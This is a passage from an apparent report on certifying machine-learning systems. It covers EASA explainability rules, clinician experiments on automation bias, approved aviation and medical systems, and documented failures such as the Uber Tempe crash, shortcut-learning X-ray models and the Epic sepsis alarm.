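EASA splits explainability into two kinds because people need explanations for different purposes and have different amounts of time to use them. Development and post-operational explainability is for engineers looking for faults, certifiers judging the design and investigators working out what happened in an accident. Operational explainability is for the people who use the system, such as pilots and air traffic controllers. For example, an engineer may have weeks to find out why a runway detector fails at one airport, while a pilot using it has seconds to decide whether to believe the runway outline on the display.

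On the development side, applicants list who needs explanations besides the users, state what each needs and document the methods that will provide it (EXP-01 to EXP-03). The explanations should at least clarify the link between inputs and outputs, help detect remaining bias and support the claim that the model has no unintended behaviour. The last aim is the hardest, because a heatmap that reveals no fault in one image is weak evidence of how the model will behave on another. EASA also puts learning assurance first and calls explainability impractical without confidence in the model's performance.

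EASA considers an explanation relevant to users only if they can use it to judge whether the system's decision is appropriate (EXP-12). The explanation might state the system's goal, the factors it used or the source of its data. It must also be clear, suitably detailed, well timed and valid. EASA suggests ways to meet most of these requirements but none for validity (EXP-17), although an invalid explanation could mislead a pilot more than no explanation would.

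### What an investigator needs

EASA asks applicants to record the data needed to explain the system's behaviour afterwards (EXP-09). Recording should start automatically, no later than when the system starts operating, and continue until the system stops. Investigators must be able to reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs and see where communication between the system and its user broke down, which may require voice recordings or pictures of the workstation. On an aircraft, the memory holding this data has to survive a crash. Airlines and manufacturers also need data from everyday operation, for example to notice when inputs drift from the conditions the system was designed for, but an ordinary recorder is enough for that.

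If the model is frozen, a complete record of its inputs is probably more useful to investigators than a stored heatmap. Suppose a detector mistook a wet motorway for a runway. Investigators could run the same model on the recorded image, then erase the lane markings and see whether the answer changes. But a camera that takes 30 colour images a second at 512 by 512 pixels produces about 85 gigabytes an hour before compression, and compression that discards fine detail could change the model's answer in the replay.

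Delseny and colleagues point out that investigators have to establish what caused a failure and which other situations would trigger it. The other situations are hard to identify because the fault arose inside the learning algorithm. Replaying one flight can reveal the cause, but finding the other triggers takes many altered versions of the scene. Operating experience with such records is also limited. Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026), in *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, reviewed 44 studies of monitoring, audit logs and similar tools, and found many proposed designs but few evaluations in realistic operation.

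### How autonomy changes the need

Delseny and colleagues distinguish three degrees of autonomy. A fully autonomous system has no operator to use an explanation, so explanations are useful mainly for investigating failures and showing that a repair works. EASA likewise sees no need for operational explainability at level 3B, where there is no user.

Some systems work alone but hand control to a person when they encounter unfamiliar conditions or their confidence drops. That person has to understand the situation, why the system handed over control, what problem it could not solve and what actions are available. Delseny and colleagues argue that the operator does not need to know the model's inner logic, and that studying it could delay a reaction that needs to be fast. For a runway detector, the message "camera dazzled, no position available, fly the approach manually" would be more useful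 than a heatmap.

Under supervised autonomy, a person watches the system's decisions and overrides the wrong ones. Delseny and colleagues consider explanations essential for a doctor who reviews a model's diagnosis, because the doctor must understand why the model chose it over the alternatives. A driver supervising a car has far less time and needs to see at once what the car is about to do and which object prompted it. Delseny and colleagues suggest drawing the detected hazards and the planned path over the driver's view.

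EASA similarly takes timing into account. A system should alert the crew before it lowers the undercarriage, because the lowered undercarriage changes how the aircraft flies. In an emergency, an explanation may not be useful until afterwards. Pilots can also learn in training how the system usually reaches its decisions, and then work out some explanations for themselves. EASA calls this latent explainability.

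### Experiments with clinicians

Supervision protects people only if the supervisor notices when the system is wrong. Medical researchers have tested whether explanations help with this.

Jabbour, Fouhey, Shepard and colleagues (2023) showed clinicians at hospitals in 13 American states written patient cases and an AI model's diagnostic predictions. They randomly assigned clinicians to see the predictions with or without image-based explanations, and some predictions came from deliberately biased models. According to a summary of *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients*, a standard model with explanations raised diagnostic accuracy by 4.4 percentage points over the clinicians' baseline. Biased predictions lowered it by 11.3 points, and explanations did not make up for the loss.

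The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. An explanation can therefore reveal a fault and still fail as a safeguard, because the reader must also recognise that the feature is irrelevant and reject the prediction.

People can find it hard to reject a prediction even when they have the expertise. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. These are the shares of mammograms the radiologists rated correctly:

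| Experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

This is automation bias, which the AI Act requires overseers to guard against. Aviation researchers described it first. The table compares good advice with bad advice, so it does not show how the radiologists would have done without advice.

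Explanations have helped in other experiments. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* cites a study by Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists used an AI to look for lung lesions in chest X-rays. They were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when they saw heatmaps along with the AI's output than when they saw the output alone. The essay attributes the gain to radiologists becoming better at telling correct outputs from incorrect ones.

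In a trial with 35 neurosurgeons, adding a heatmap to an AI prediction had almost no benefit. Each surgeon read 25 brain scans, first alone, then with the prediction, and finally with the heatmap as well. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) reports accuracy of 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the prediction and 88.5% with both. Across the 875 readings, the prediction added about 46 correct answers. The heatmap added another seven, which was not a statistically significant gain and might have come from looking at the scan again.

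The same review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) at low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 118 participants understood and trusted counterfactual explanations more than two kinds of attribution, but they were not experts. In another, 97 surveyed clinicians rated heatmaps highly for trust. In a critical system, high trust helps only if people stop trusting the system when it is wrong.

The results may be mixed partly because people can check some explanations but not others. A radiologist can see whether a highlighted spot on an X-ray resembles a lesion, and a pilot can compare the outline of a runway with the view through the window. Neither can check a list of weights in this way. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which people's reliance on AI depended more on whether they could verify a claim than on whether they received an explanation.

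### When accuracy rises but fewer errors get caught

Mishra and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 240 people judged used-car prices with the help of an AI system that was right 75% of the time. The researchers measured separately how often participants followed correct advice and overrode wrong advice. Explanations made participants' decisions more accurate, but this was because participants followed the advice more often, whether it was right or wrong.

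A simple formula shows why this distinction matters for safety. Suppose a model is wrong in a share e of cases. A supervisor corrects a share c of its errors, but also wrongly overrides a share r of its correct outputs. The final error rate is

e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × r

Suppose the model is wrong in 10% of cases (e), and the supervisor catches 50% of its errors (c) and wrongly overrides 10% of its correct outputs (r). The final error rate is then 5% + 9% = 14%. If explanations make the supervisor more willing to accept any output, so that c falls to 40% and r to 5%, the final error rate drops to 6% + 4.5% = 10.5%, but the share of cases in which a model error gets through rises from 5% to 6%. If a wrong override only means the pilot has to fly another approach, while an undetected error could cause a crash, the explanations have made the team more dangerous even though it makes fewer errors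 overall.

A supervisor who catches 40% of errors, as in this example, reduces them by a factor of only 1.7, compared with 1,000 for the satellite-navigation monitor assumed in the runway example. Trained pilots may catch far more than 40%, but an applicant would have to show that they do.

Extra information can also persuade people without informing them. The car-price system combined an assessment based on photographs with one based on specifications. When participants could see that the two agreed, they followed the advice more often, although it was no more likely to be right. Seeing the two disagree did not change their decisions. A cockpit display that shows when two models agree could have the same effect if both models tend to make the same mistakes.

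Reviews of earlier experiments had similar results. Mishra and colleagues cite one covering 106 experiments, in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. In another, AI assistance improved performance, but adding explanations did not improve it further. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* (2025) found that the correctness of the AI's advice and clinicians' prior attitudes to AI had more consistent effects than explainability.

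### Time pressure and trust

*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026) identified 11 studies, out of 57, in which clinicians' trust matched the AI's competence. Three of these still reported problems such as over-reliance, particularly when explanations seemed very reassuring or time was short. One of the 11 deliberately mixed correct and incorrect recommendations, and found that explanations improved clinicians' overall ability to accept the correct ones and reject the incorrect ones.

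Having people decide before they see the AI's answer may reduce over-reliance on it. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, which reports face-matching experiments, cites preliminary evidence for this effect. The method suits a doctor reading scans better than a pilot on final approach, who has no time to make the decision twice.

EASA suggests that users who trust a system may accept less detailed explanations, while distrustful users may want more. This makes sense for workload, but it would leave the most trusting users with the least information for spotting errors. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (2026) warns that clinicians with too little trust may also reject good advice. It describes the aim as calibrated reliance, in which people know when to accept, check or reject an output.

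### Does certification need explainability at all?

Supporters of requiring explanations argue that tests cover only the conditions someone included. In the icing example from the section on robustness proofs, a sound model and a compromised one gave identical results on every test flight and differed only in their sensitivity to the icing sensor. If an authority cannot find the cause of an accident, it cannot tell whether the rest of the fleet is safe to fly.

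Opponents reply that measured performance is better evidence. Experience had shown that aspirin worked, so doctors prescribed it for about 70 years before researchers discovered how it relieves pain. Cima and colleagues partly agree, arguing that a statistical analysis of how often and in what ways a network fails is itself an explanation that a regulator can understand. They also warn that using explanation methods without clear requirements can create unjustified confidence.

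The comparison with drugs works only where failures are common enough to measure. Testing alone can support the limit for a major failure, but the applicant needs further evidence for the hazardous and catastrophic limits. Post-hoc explanations are weak evidence because nobody knows how many faults they miss. A proof, an independent monitor or a readable model gives the assessor stronger evidence.

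One advantage of explanations over tests and data checks is that they can point to a factor nobody thought of. Cima and colleagues recall a well-known story, possibly folklore, about a tank detector that had learned to recognise the time of day instead of tanks. They note that the training data broke a basic rule, since pictures with and without tanks should have been spread evenly over the day. A data check would have revealed this only if someone had thought to look at the time of day. A heatmap highlighting the sky or the shadows might have prompted someone to do so.

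Another proposal is to make the requirement for explanations depend on risk. *AI agents in Alzheimer's disease management* cites a review which concluded that accurate but opaque models can be acceptable for low-risk screening, while high-risk treatment requires a full justification. However, a convincing but wrong explanation also does the most harm in high-risk decisions, so a stricter requirement for explanations is useful only with a stricter test of whether they work.

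*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* argues that people rely on human experts' explanations even though these often don't match how the experts reached their judgements either. But doctors also have to pass examinations and practise under supervision, so the comparison supports measuring performance at least as much as it supports explanations.

The need to find the cause of an accident is a good reason to require complete records and access to the exact model, but a weaker reason to require a heatmap in the cockpit.

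### Explanations in a safety case

An assurance case, also called a safety case, is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) divide safety cases into claims, evidence and the arguments that connect them. Their categories include causal or explanatory arguments and mechanistic evidence, which concerns a model's inner workings. They caution that arguments based on understanding each component cannot fully apply to large neural networks, because nobody can yet interpret their internal mechanisms in causal terms.

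Explanation evidence is therefore most useful for narrow claims that someone can test. "The model is explainable" is too vague to support a safety argument. For the runway detector, a safety case could use claims like these:

| Claim | Explanation evidence | What would make it count |
|---|---|---|
| The detector does not rely on the sky | Heatmaps of test images | The method has found planted faults at a known rate, and replacing the sky does not change the output |
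| Pilots reject wrong positions in time | Runway outline on the display | A simulator trial with wrong positions and a realistic workload |
| Pilots can take over safely | Message giving the reason and the fallback | Measured time until the pilot takes the right action |
| Investigators can find the cause of an error | Recorded inputs and outputs | A team that has not been told about a planted fault finds it from the records |

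A trial with pilots could use a method from medicine. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the person's first decision, the AI's result and the person's final decision, then counting changes from right to wrong as well as from wrong to right. A comparison group should see the same outputs without explanations. If the user also controls the input, the trial has to include that step. When 20 operators scanned the same five patients with a live ultrasound system, the AI's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on the operator, and its advice did not improve their biopsy recommendations.

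The rule of three gives the minimum size of a trial with pilots. To show with 95% confidence that pilots miss fewer than one in ten wrong positions, the applicant needs to test about 30 wrong positions, and the pilots must catch every one. To show that they miss fewer than one in 100, the applicant needs about 300. The trial should involve many different pilots, because one alert pilot catching 30 errors is weak evidence of how other pilots would perform.

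Making the test realistic is harder. The ordinary network in the runway example gave a wrong position on 0.3% of approaches, so collecting 30 errors would take about 10,000 simulated approaches. The applicant would have to plant errors much more often, and pilots who see an error every few approaches will probably watch more closely than pilots who have not seen one for a year. The measured catch rate would then be too high to use in the safety analysis. If pilots catch no more errors with the explanation than without it, the applicant can keep the display for convenience but cannot count the explanation as a safeguard.

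## Learned systems that were approved, and the evidence they offered

Real applicants have mostly chosen tasks easier than finding a runway. Collins Aerospace, an American aircraft electronics maker, chose one of the easiest for its agreement with the FAA on a learned function.

### A cruise-level adviser at level D

Collins's Recommended Cruise Level function suggests the best altitude to the pilot. A conventional algorithm can calculate this but needs a lot of computing, so Collins used a compact neural network instead. The pilot can ignore the suggestion, and the function has assurance level D. Bezzecchi and colleagues write that the low stakes were deliberate, so that both sides could concentrate on what new evidence a network needs. One of the three authors, Darren Cofer, works at Collins, so this is partly the applicant's own account.

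Collins sent the FAA a white paper describing the network's design, operational design domain, training data and training procedure, along with test results for accuracy and reliability. Collins and the FAA then agreed on a method of compliance and recorded it in issue paper SP06883WI-Q. It applies to several Technical Standard Orders, which are the FAA's minimum performance standards for types of equipment.

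The agreement settles what evidence will count for this network in this function, but it does not approve a product. A manufacturer still has to show that its equipment complies, and installation in an aircraft needs separate approval. Bezzecchi and colleagues present the project as showing that existing processes can certify learned algorithms, but they do not report that the FAA has approved the finished product or that any aircraft flies with it.

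They stress that the FAA did not relax its usual rigour for the network. But level D requires neither tests of low-level requirements nor structural coverage, the two places where a learned model breaks the chain of evidence. By starting at level D, Collins and the FAA avoided most of the problem, so their agreement is a weak precedent for stricter levels.

Robustness is also easier to test here than in a camera-based system. As with the ACAS Xu networks, engineers can compare the network with the calculation it replaces at as many points as their resources allow. The evidence that Bezzecchi and colleagues list includes no explanations of individual suggestions.

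### EASA's first candidate

EASA's first approval was expected to be a traffic detector from Daedalean, the Swiss company that wrote the reports on neural networks with the agency. The version for aeroplanes, PilotEye, uses one to four cameras and a computer. According to AOPA, an American association of aircraft owners and pilots, PilotEye backs up existing traffic-avoidance systems by looking for objects such as birds, gliders and parachutes. Avionics News (2023) gives its assurance level as C, the level for major failures.

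As of late 2026, there is no public sign that EASA has approved this detector or any other learned system for the cockpit. In September, EASA described its AI work to the Asian and Pacific authorities but named no approved product, and Ryan reported only proposals and demonstrations from the agency's AI conference that month.

The expected certification date has slipped repeatedly. Daedalean applied in December 2021 and planned to have the certificate in 2023. In October 2024, EASA's AI programme manager said a first certification of an assistance system was possible in 2025 (Dubois, *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year*). By June 2025 the forecast was the end of that year (AIN, 2025), and CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* later mentions early 2026.

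In July 2026, EASA approved a system for Embraer's E2 airliner that warns pilots when the aircraft may run off the end of the runway, but this is not clear evidence that EASA has approved a learned system. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, expected the first AI applications to include such warning systems. However, Donald (2026), in *Runway Overrun System Approved for Embraer's E2 Airliner by EASA*, mentions only "predictive algorithms" that calculate landing performance, and engineers can write those from physics without learning.

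EASA's *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022), a special condition, has provided the legal basis for approving a learned system since April 2022. EASA issued it after applicants in recent projects proposed to include a neural network, and it requires applicants to comply with every applicable objective in the first issue of the concept paper. EASA said the special condition was necessary because its specifications for small aeroplanes did not adequately cover explainability or the ethical assessment of AI. EASA lists robustness among the challenges, but not among these gaps. Explainability was therefore part of the reason for new rules in Europe, whereas the FAA's agreement with Collins seems not to have involved it.

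Daedalean also helped shape the objectives it now has to meet. The company says EASA used its concept of learning assurance in the first guidance. Aviation Week's *Daedalean Advances First AI Applications With EASA Project* describes a second joint study, which developed the concept further over ten months. A regulator with no experience of neural networks needs outside expertise, but objectives written with one applicant may suit that applicant's design better than others.

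The remaining work probably includes the hardest part. By June 2025, the FAA and EASA had completed two of four audits. These normally cover planning, development, verification and the final review, in that order, so the regulators had yet to review most of the test evidence. Flight tests alone can't supply enough of that evidence. The helicopter version has reportedly flown more than 1,200 hours, which is about 0.4% of the 300,000 failure-free hours that the rule of three requires for a major failure.

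Destinus bought Daedalean in December 2025 for 180 million Swiss francs. ASDNews (2025) reports that civil work will continue while defence applications speed up. It is unclear whether the sale affected the timetable.

### An eye test without an eye doctor

Regulators have allowed learned systems to work with less human supervision in medicine. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the blood vessels that can lead to blindness. Staff at an ordinary clinic take the photographs. The system then either refers the patient to a specialist or recommends another test in 12 months, and no doctor has to check the images first.

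*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports a trial that enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten primary-care sites. An independent reading centre judged the same eyes as the system, using better photographs and three-dimensional scans. Of the 819 people with complete results, 198 had more than mild disease. The system detected 173 of them and correctly cleared 556 of the other 621.

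After adjustment for how the trial recruited patients, sensitivity was 87.2% against a target of 85%, and specificity was 90.7% against a target of 82.5%. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true sensitivity could be below the target. Abràmoff founded the company that makes the system, although the independent reading centre reduces the risk of bias.

IDx-DR comes closer to an interpretable design than the other systems here. Separate detectors look for signs that eye doctors recognize, such as tiny bulges in the blood vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits, and another algorithm combines their outputs into one result. This design resembles a concept bottleneck. Engineers can test each detector against lesions that experts have marked, and several detectors overlap, so one detector's failure doesn't necessarily change the result. But the detectors include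 neural networks that nobody can interpret, and the trial tested only the final result.

The FDA did not require this structure. For this type of device, its regulation requires clinical performance data, a description of the algorithm, an account of how the camera affects performance, operator training and a protocol for judging later changes. It does not require the device to explain a result to the patient or the clinic.

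The practical evidence of robustness comes from the trial, which covered ten sites and ordinary staff but only one model of camera, and the authorisation specified that camera. The system also checks image quality and gives no result if the pictures are too poor, which happened to about 4% of patients in the trial. This check works like a runtime monitor, with a visit to an eye doctor as the fallback.

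In other settings, many more patients may need that fallback. *Validation of automated screening for referable diabetic retinopathy with the IDx-DR device in the Hoorn Diabetes Care System* (Van der Heijden et al., 2018) reports a test of a version of the system in routine Dutch diabetes care. Only 898 of 1,415 people (63.5%) had images that both the experts and the device considered good enough. Sensitivity was 91% by one grading scheme and 68% by another, so the figure depends on which definition of the disease the assessor accepts, as well as on the model.

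Later evidence concerns access to care more than accuracy. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf et al., 2024) describes a trial that randomly assigned 164 people aged 8 to 21 to either the AI test during a diabetes appointment or a referral to an eye doctor. Everyone in the AI group completed the examination, compared with 22% of those referred. A test that misses one case in eight can still find far more disease than an excellent examination that most patients do not attend. The FDA had authorised the system only for patients aged 22 or older, and the trial does not establish how accurate it is in younger patients.

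### Breast screening, where proof of benefit came later

A regulator can allow a device to be sold before anyone knows whether it helps patients. Transpara, from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical, marks suspicious areas on mammograms and gives each examination a risk score. *Detection of Breast Cancer with Mammography* (Rodríguez-Ruiz et al., 2019) describes a test in which 14 radiologists read 240 old examinations with and without an early version of the software. Their average AUC was 0.87 without it and 0.89 with it. The study is useful evidence about reading images, but 100 of the 240 women had cancer, compared with well under 1 in 100 in ordinary screening, and the readings did not affect any patient's care.

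The Swedish MASAI trial tested the software in real screening. Researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported reading or to the standard reading by two radiologists. In the AI group, one radiologist read most examinations, and two read those with the highest risk score. Gommers and colleagues (2026) report the full results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*:

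| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers (diagnosed between screenings) | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

An earlier analysis of the trial had found that radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%.

Interval cancers matter most because they include the tumours that screening missed. Their rate was 12% lower with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, so the trial shows that the AI-supported method is not much worse by this measure, but not that it is better.

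AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra tumours would probably have been found at a later screening, or never. Early discovery may help some of these women, but others may have been treated unnecessarily. Roughly a third of the improvement in sensitivity comes from fewer interval cancers, since sensitivity would have been 76.2% if the AI group had found only 262 cancers and still had 82 interval cancers. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

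The trial still provides the strongest evidence of the four cases about a system in use. It measured radiologists and software together, so the result already includes the effect of any tendency to follow the software's bad suggestions. It cannot show whether the marks on the images helped, because no group had the risk scores without them. It also covers only one product in one country's screening programme, with experienced radiologists.

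### What stood in for the missing properties

| | Cruise-level adviser | Traffic detector | Retinopathy test | Mammography support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Method agreed with the FAA | No approval announced | Authorised in 2018 | On the market before the trial |
| Effect of a failure | Minor | Major | Missed or late treatment | Missed cancer or needless recall |
| Evidence of robustness | Tests within the stated domain | Audits incomplete in June 2025 | Ten sites, one camera model | Large trial in routine screening |
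| Interpretability | Opaque network | Opaque network | Named lesion detectors, opaque inside | Opaque network |
| Explanations | None in the listed evidence | Required by EASA | None required | Marks on the image, not tested separately |
| What stands behind it | Pilot | Pilot and other traffic systems | Image check, specialist, repeat test | One or two radiologists |

All four systems have a narrow task and a model that does not learn during use. Only the two aviation systems have low criticality, partly because of EASA's policy and partly because the applicants chose it. Their low criticality is therefore weak evidence about whether a learned system could meet a stricter level. That question is still being researched. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026), a report for the FAA by researchers at GE, concerns a function at the strictest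 level, but it is not an approval.

The retinopathy test fits the pattern least well. An error can cause a patient to lose their sight, and nobody reviews a negative result before the patient goes home. The main protection is the next test, a year later. Two consecutive tests would miss only about 1.6% of cases if the misses were independent, but they may not be, because a lesion that the system cannot recognise this year may look much the same next year.

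EASA warned in September that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. With the traffic detector, for example, a pilot may have no way to notice an aircraft the detector missed except by looking out of the window, the task the detector was meant to help with.

Robustness is the only one of the three properties with substantial evidence, and only in a practical sense. The two medical systems worked across ordinary variation in patients, staff and images, but neither trial included deliberate attacks or proofs of local robustness. No authority required a model that a person can follow, and the developer chose to use lesion detectors. EASA requires explainability but has not yet issued its first approval. For the retinopathy test, the FDA accepted trial results in place of explanations.

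An aviation authority would learn much less from a trial of the same size. Researchers can measure a miss rate of 13% fairly well with 819 patients, but 819 error-free flights would show only that failures occur on fewer than about 1 flight in 270.

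## Failures in use, and which requirement they bear on

The approved systems had narrow tasks and, where trials exist, mostly performed them well. This section covers four cases that went wrong, each documented well enough to locate the failure.

No authority had certified any of the four systems the way aviation authorities certify software. The Uber test car was a prototype, and the chest X-ray models were research. The sepsis alarm reached hospitals as part of a patient-records system, without FDA review. Waymo's driverless taxis carry the public and are regulated through permits and recalls, but no authority has approved their software against stated assurance levels. The cases show how learned systems fail, but they give much less evidence about whether certification would have prevented those failures.

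A bad outcome also doesn't prove that the model was at fault. Tambon and colleagues describe ISO/PAS 21448, a car-industry standard for hazards that arise when nothing has broken, and conclude from it that a model can work as trained but not as intended. The fault may lie in the specification, the system around the model, or the people supervising it.

### The pedestrian in Tempe

Shortly before 10 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system, and an operator sat at the wheel to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*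 (2019).

The sensors worked. Radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was still more than 100 metres away. The system then kept changing its classification of her:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and other | Alternately stationary and along the neighbouring lane |
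| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

An unstable label need not have been fatal, because the pedestrian's successive positions showed that she was moving towards the car's lane. But whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the earlier positions and predicted a path from the new label alone. It assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow the lane, and that an object classed as "other" would stay where it was. Even the right label might not have been enough at first, because the software gave pedestrians no goal of crossing unless they were near a crosswalk. It could, however, predict a crossing from their movement if it kept classifying them as pedestrians.

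Under the system's own braking limits, a car at that speed (about 71 km/h) needs roughly 42 metres to stop, a distance it covers in just over two seconds when it isn't braking. A correct prediction at any time in the first three seconds after detection would have left enough room to stop.

The software did not detect the emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact, and it then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it feared false alarms would cause violent, unnecessary manoeuvres. After the delay, the software was designed to brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Hard braking no longer could, so the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h).

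The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking, something close to the independent monitor described earlier. Uber's system switched it off whenever it was controlling the car, partly because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement and found that its braking would have avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so the real result could have been worse.

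The operator was the remaining safeguard. A few months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each car from two people to one. The operator had spent about a third of the drive looking down towards her phone, and she looked up about one second before impact. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, poor oversight of its operators and too little protection against automation complacency. This is the gradual loss of attention in people who supervise a machine that usually works.

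Robustness was the most clearly missing of the three properties, since the classification kept changing as the car approached a single object. A test of whether the classification stayed stable across successive sensor readings could have exposed this, but a proof of local robustness would not have covered the changing view from a moving car.

The more serious faults were in rules that people had written. The design discarded tracking history and made no provision for jaywalkers, which anyone reading it could have seen. A functional hazard assessment that covered people crossing in the wrong place should have led to a requirement, and a single staged test would have checked it. Uber's cars had already driven this route about 50,000 times, but even if the software had never changed, that many trips without a death would show only that deaths occur on fewer than about 1 trip in 17,000.

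After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions and account for pedestrians crossing anywhere. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new version braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. Investigators could be this precise without a heatmap because the car had recorded what it detected, predicted and planned. This supports EASA's demand for such records.

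### X-ray models that recognised the hospital

The Tempe car failed on an unusual scene. A model can also fail in ordinary use, despite excellent test results, because of shortcut learning, in which it learns a pattern that predicts the right answer in its training data but is not reliably connected to the task.

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Of the Mount Sinai images, 34.2% were labelled as pneumonia, compared with only 1.2% of the NIH images, so a network could do well by recognising where an image came from.

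About 92% of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the images without pneumonia came from the NIH. Suppose a program ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image. If we draw one image with pneumonia and one without, the program ranks them correctly in 0.92 × 0.80, or about 74%, of cases. In another 25%, both images come from the same place, and these ties count half. The AUC is therefore about 0.86, close to the 0.861 that the researchers reported for ranking images by source alone.

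Their network scored 0.931 on new images from the same two institutions and 0.815 on images from a third, in Indiana. Another network, trained to identify the source of an image, was right more than 99.9% of the time. Heatmaps suggested that it relied partly on the corners of the image, where technicians place metal markers to show left and right. These markers differ between hospitals.

Models for detecting COVID-19 in radiographs had the same weakness. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, studied networks whose positive and negative training images came from different collections. The networks did extremely well on new images from those collections and much worse on images from elsewhere. Heatmaps again highlighted text and markers outside the lungs. The researchers also trained a second kind of network to alter negative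 images so that they would pass as positive, and this network often changed the same features.

The model's failure began with the choice of data. The model was not robust to distribution shift, and adversarial testing would not have revealed this, because the small changes made in such testing leave a metal marker visible.

The heatmaps suggested a cause that the researchers could test, for example by covering the markers. But the drop in accuracy at a third hospital had already shown that something was wrong, and a table of pneumonia rates by hospital would have revealed the risk before training began.

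The hospital markers were present in the test images and inflated the measured accuracy, unlike the dormant icing sensor used earlier to illustrate the theorem by Shakhovska and colleagues. Testing on images from another hospital was enough to expose the markers.

An outside test can miss misleading patterns. For example, the link between asthma and survival in the earlier pneumonia data would probably have held at any hospital that treated asthmatic patients just as promptly.

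### A sepsis alarm outside the developer's data

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early antibiotics save lives. Epic, whose software holds the patient records of many American hospitals, supplied an alarm that recalculated each patient's risk of sepsis throughout the stay. Hundreds of hospitals used it before anyone outside the company had published a large test. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) then checked it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*:

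| | Result |
|---|---|
| AUC reported by the developer | 0.76 to 0.83 |
| AUC at Michigan | 0.63 |
| Stays with sepsis | 2,552 |
| Of these, stays in which the alarm sounded | 843 (33%) |
| Stays without sepsis in which the alarm sounded | 6,128 (17%) |

Only about one alert in eight concerned a patient with sepsis, and doctors had often already noticed those cases themselves. Only 183 of the patients the alarm flagged, or one in 38, had sepsis and had not received antibiotics in time. Staff who check 38 alerts to find one such patient may soon stop checking carefully, which would weaken their supervision of the model.

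The reasons for the gap are less certain than in the X-ray case. Michigan's patients may have differed from those at the hospitals that supplied Epic's training data. The definition of sepsis may matter as much. No single test shows when sepsis begins, and if developers date its onset partly by when a doctor responded, an alert can count as correct even though doctors are already treating the patient. That would be a fault in the specification, because hospitals wanted an alarm before doctors suspected sepsis.

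The alarm used logistic regression, a readable method, but was opaque because its details were proprietary. The details of COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending, were also proprietary.

A small local test would have revealed the weakness. With about 1,400 stays, about 100 of them with sepsis, a hospital can estimate the AUC to within about 0.06, enough to distinguish 0.63 from 0.76. A hospital as large as Michigan's admits that many patients in about two weeks, and could run the alarm silently during that period to compare the alerts with the diagnoses before showing any alerts to staff.

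### Waymo's closed lanes

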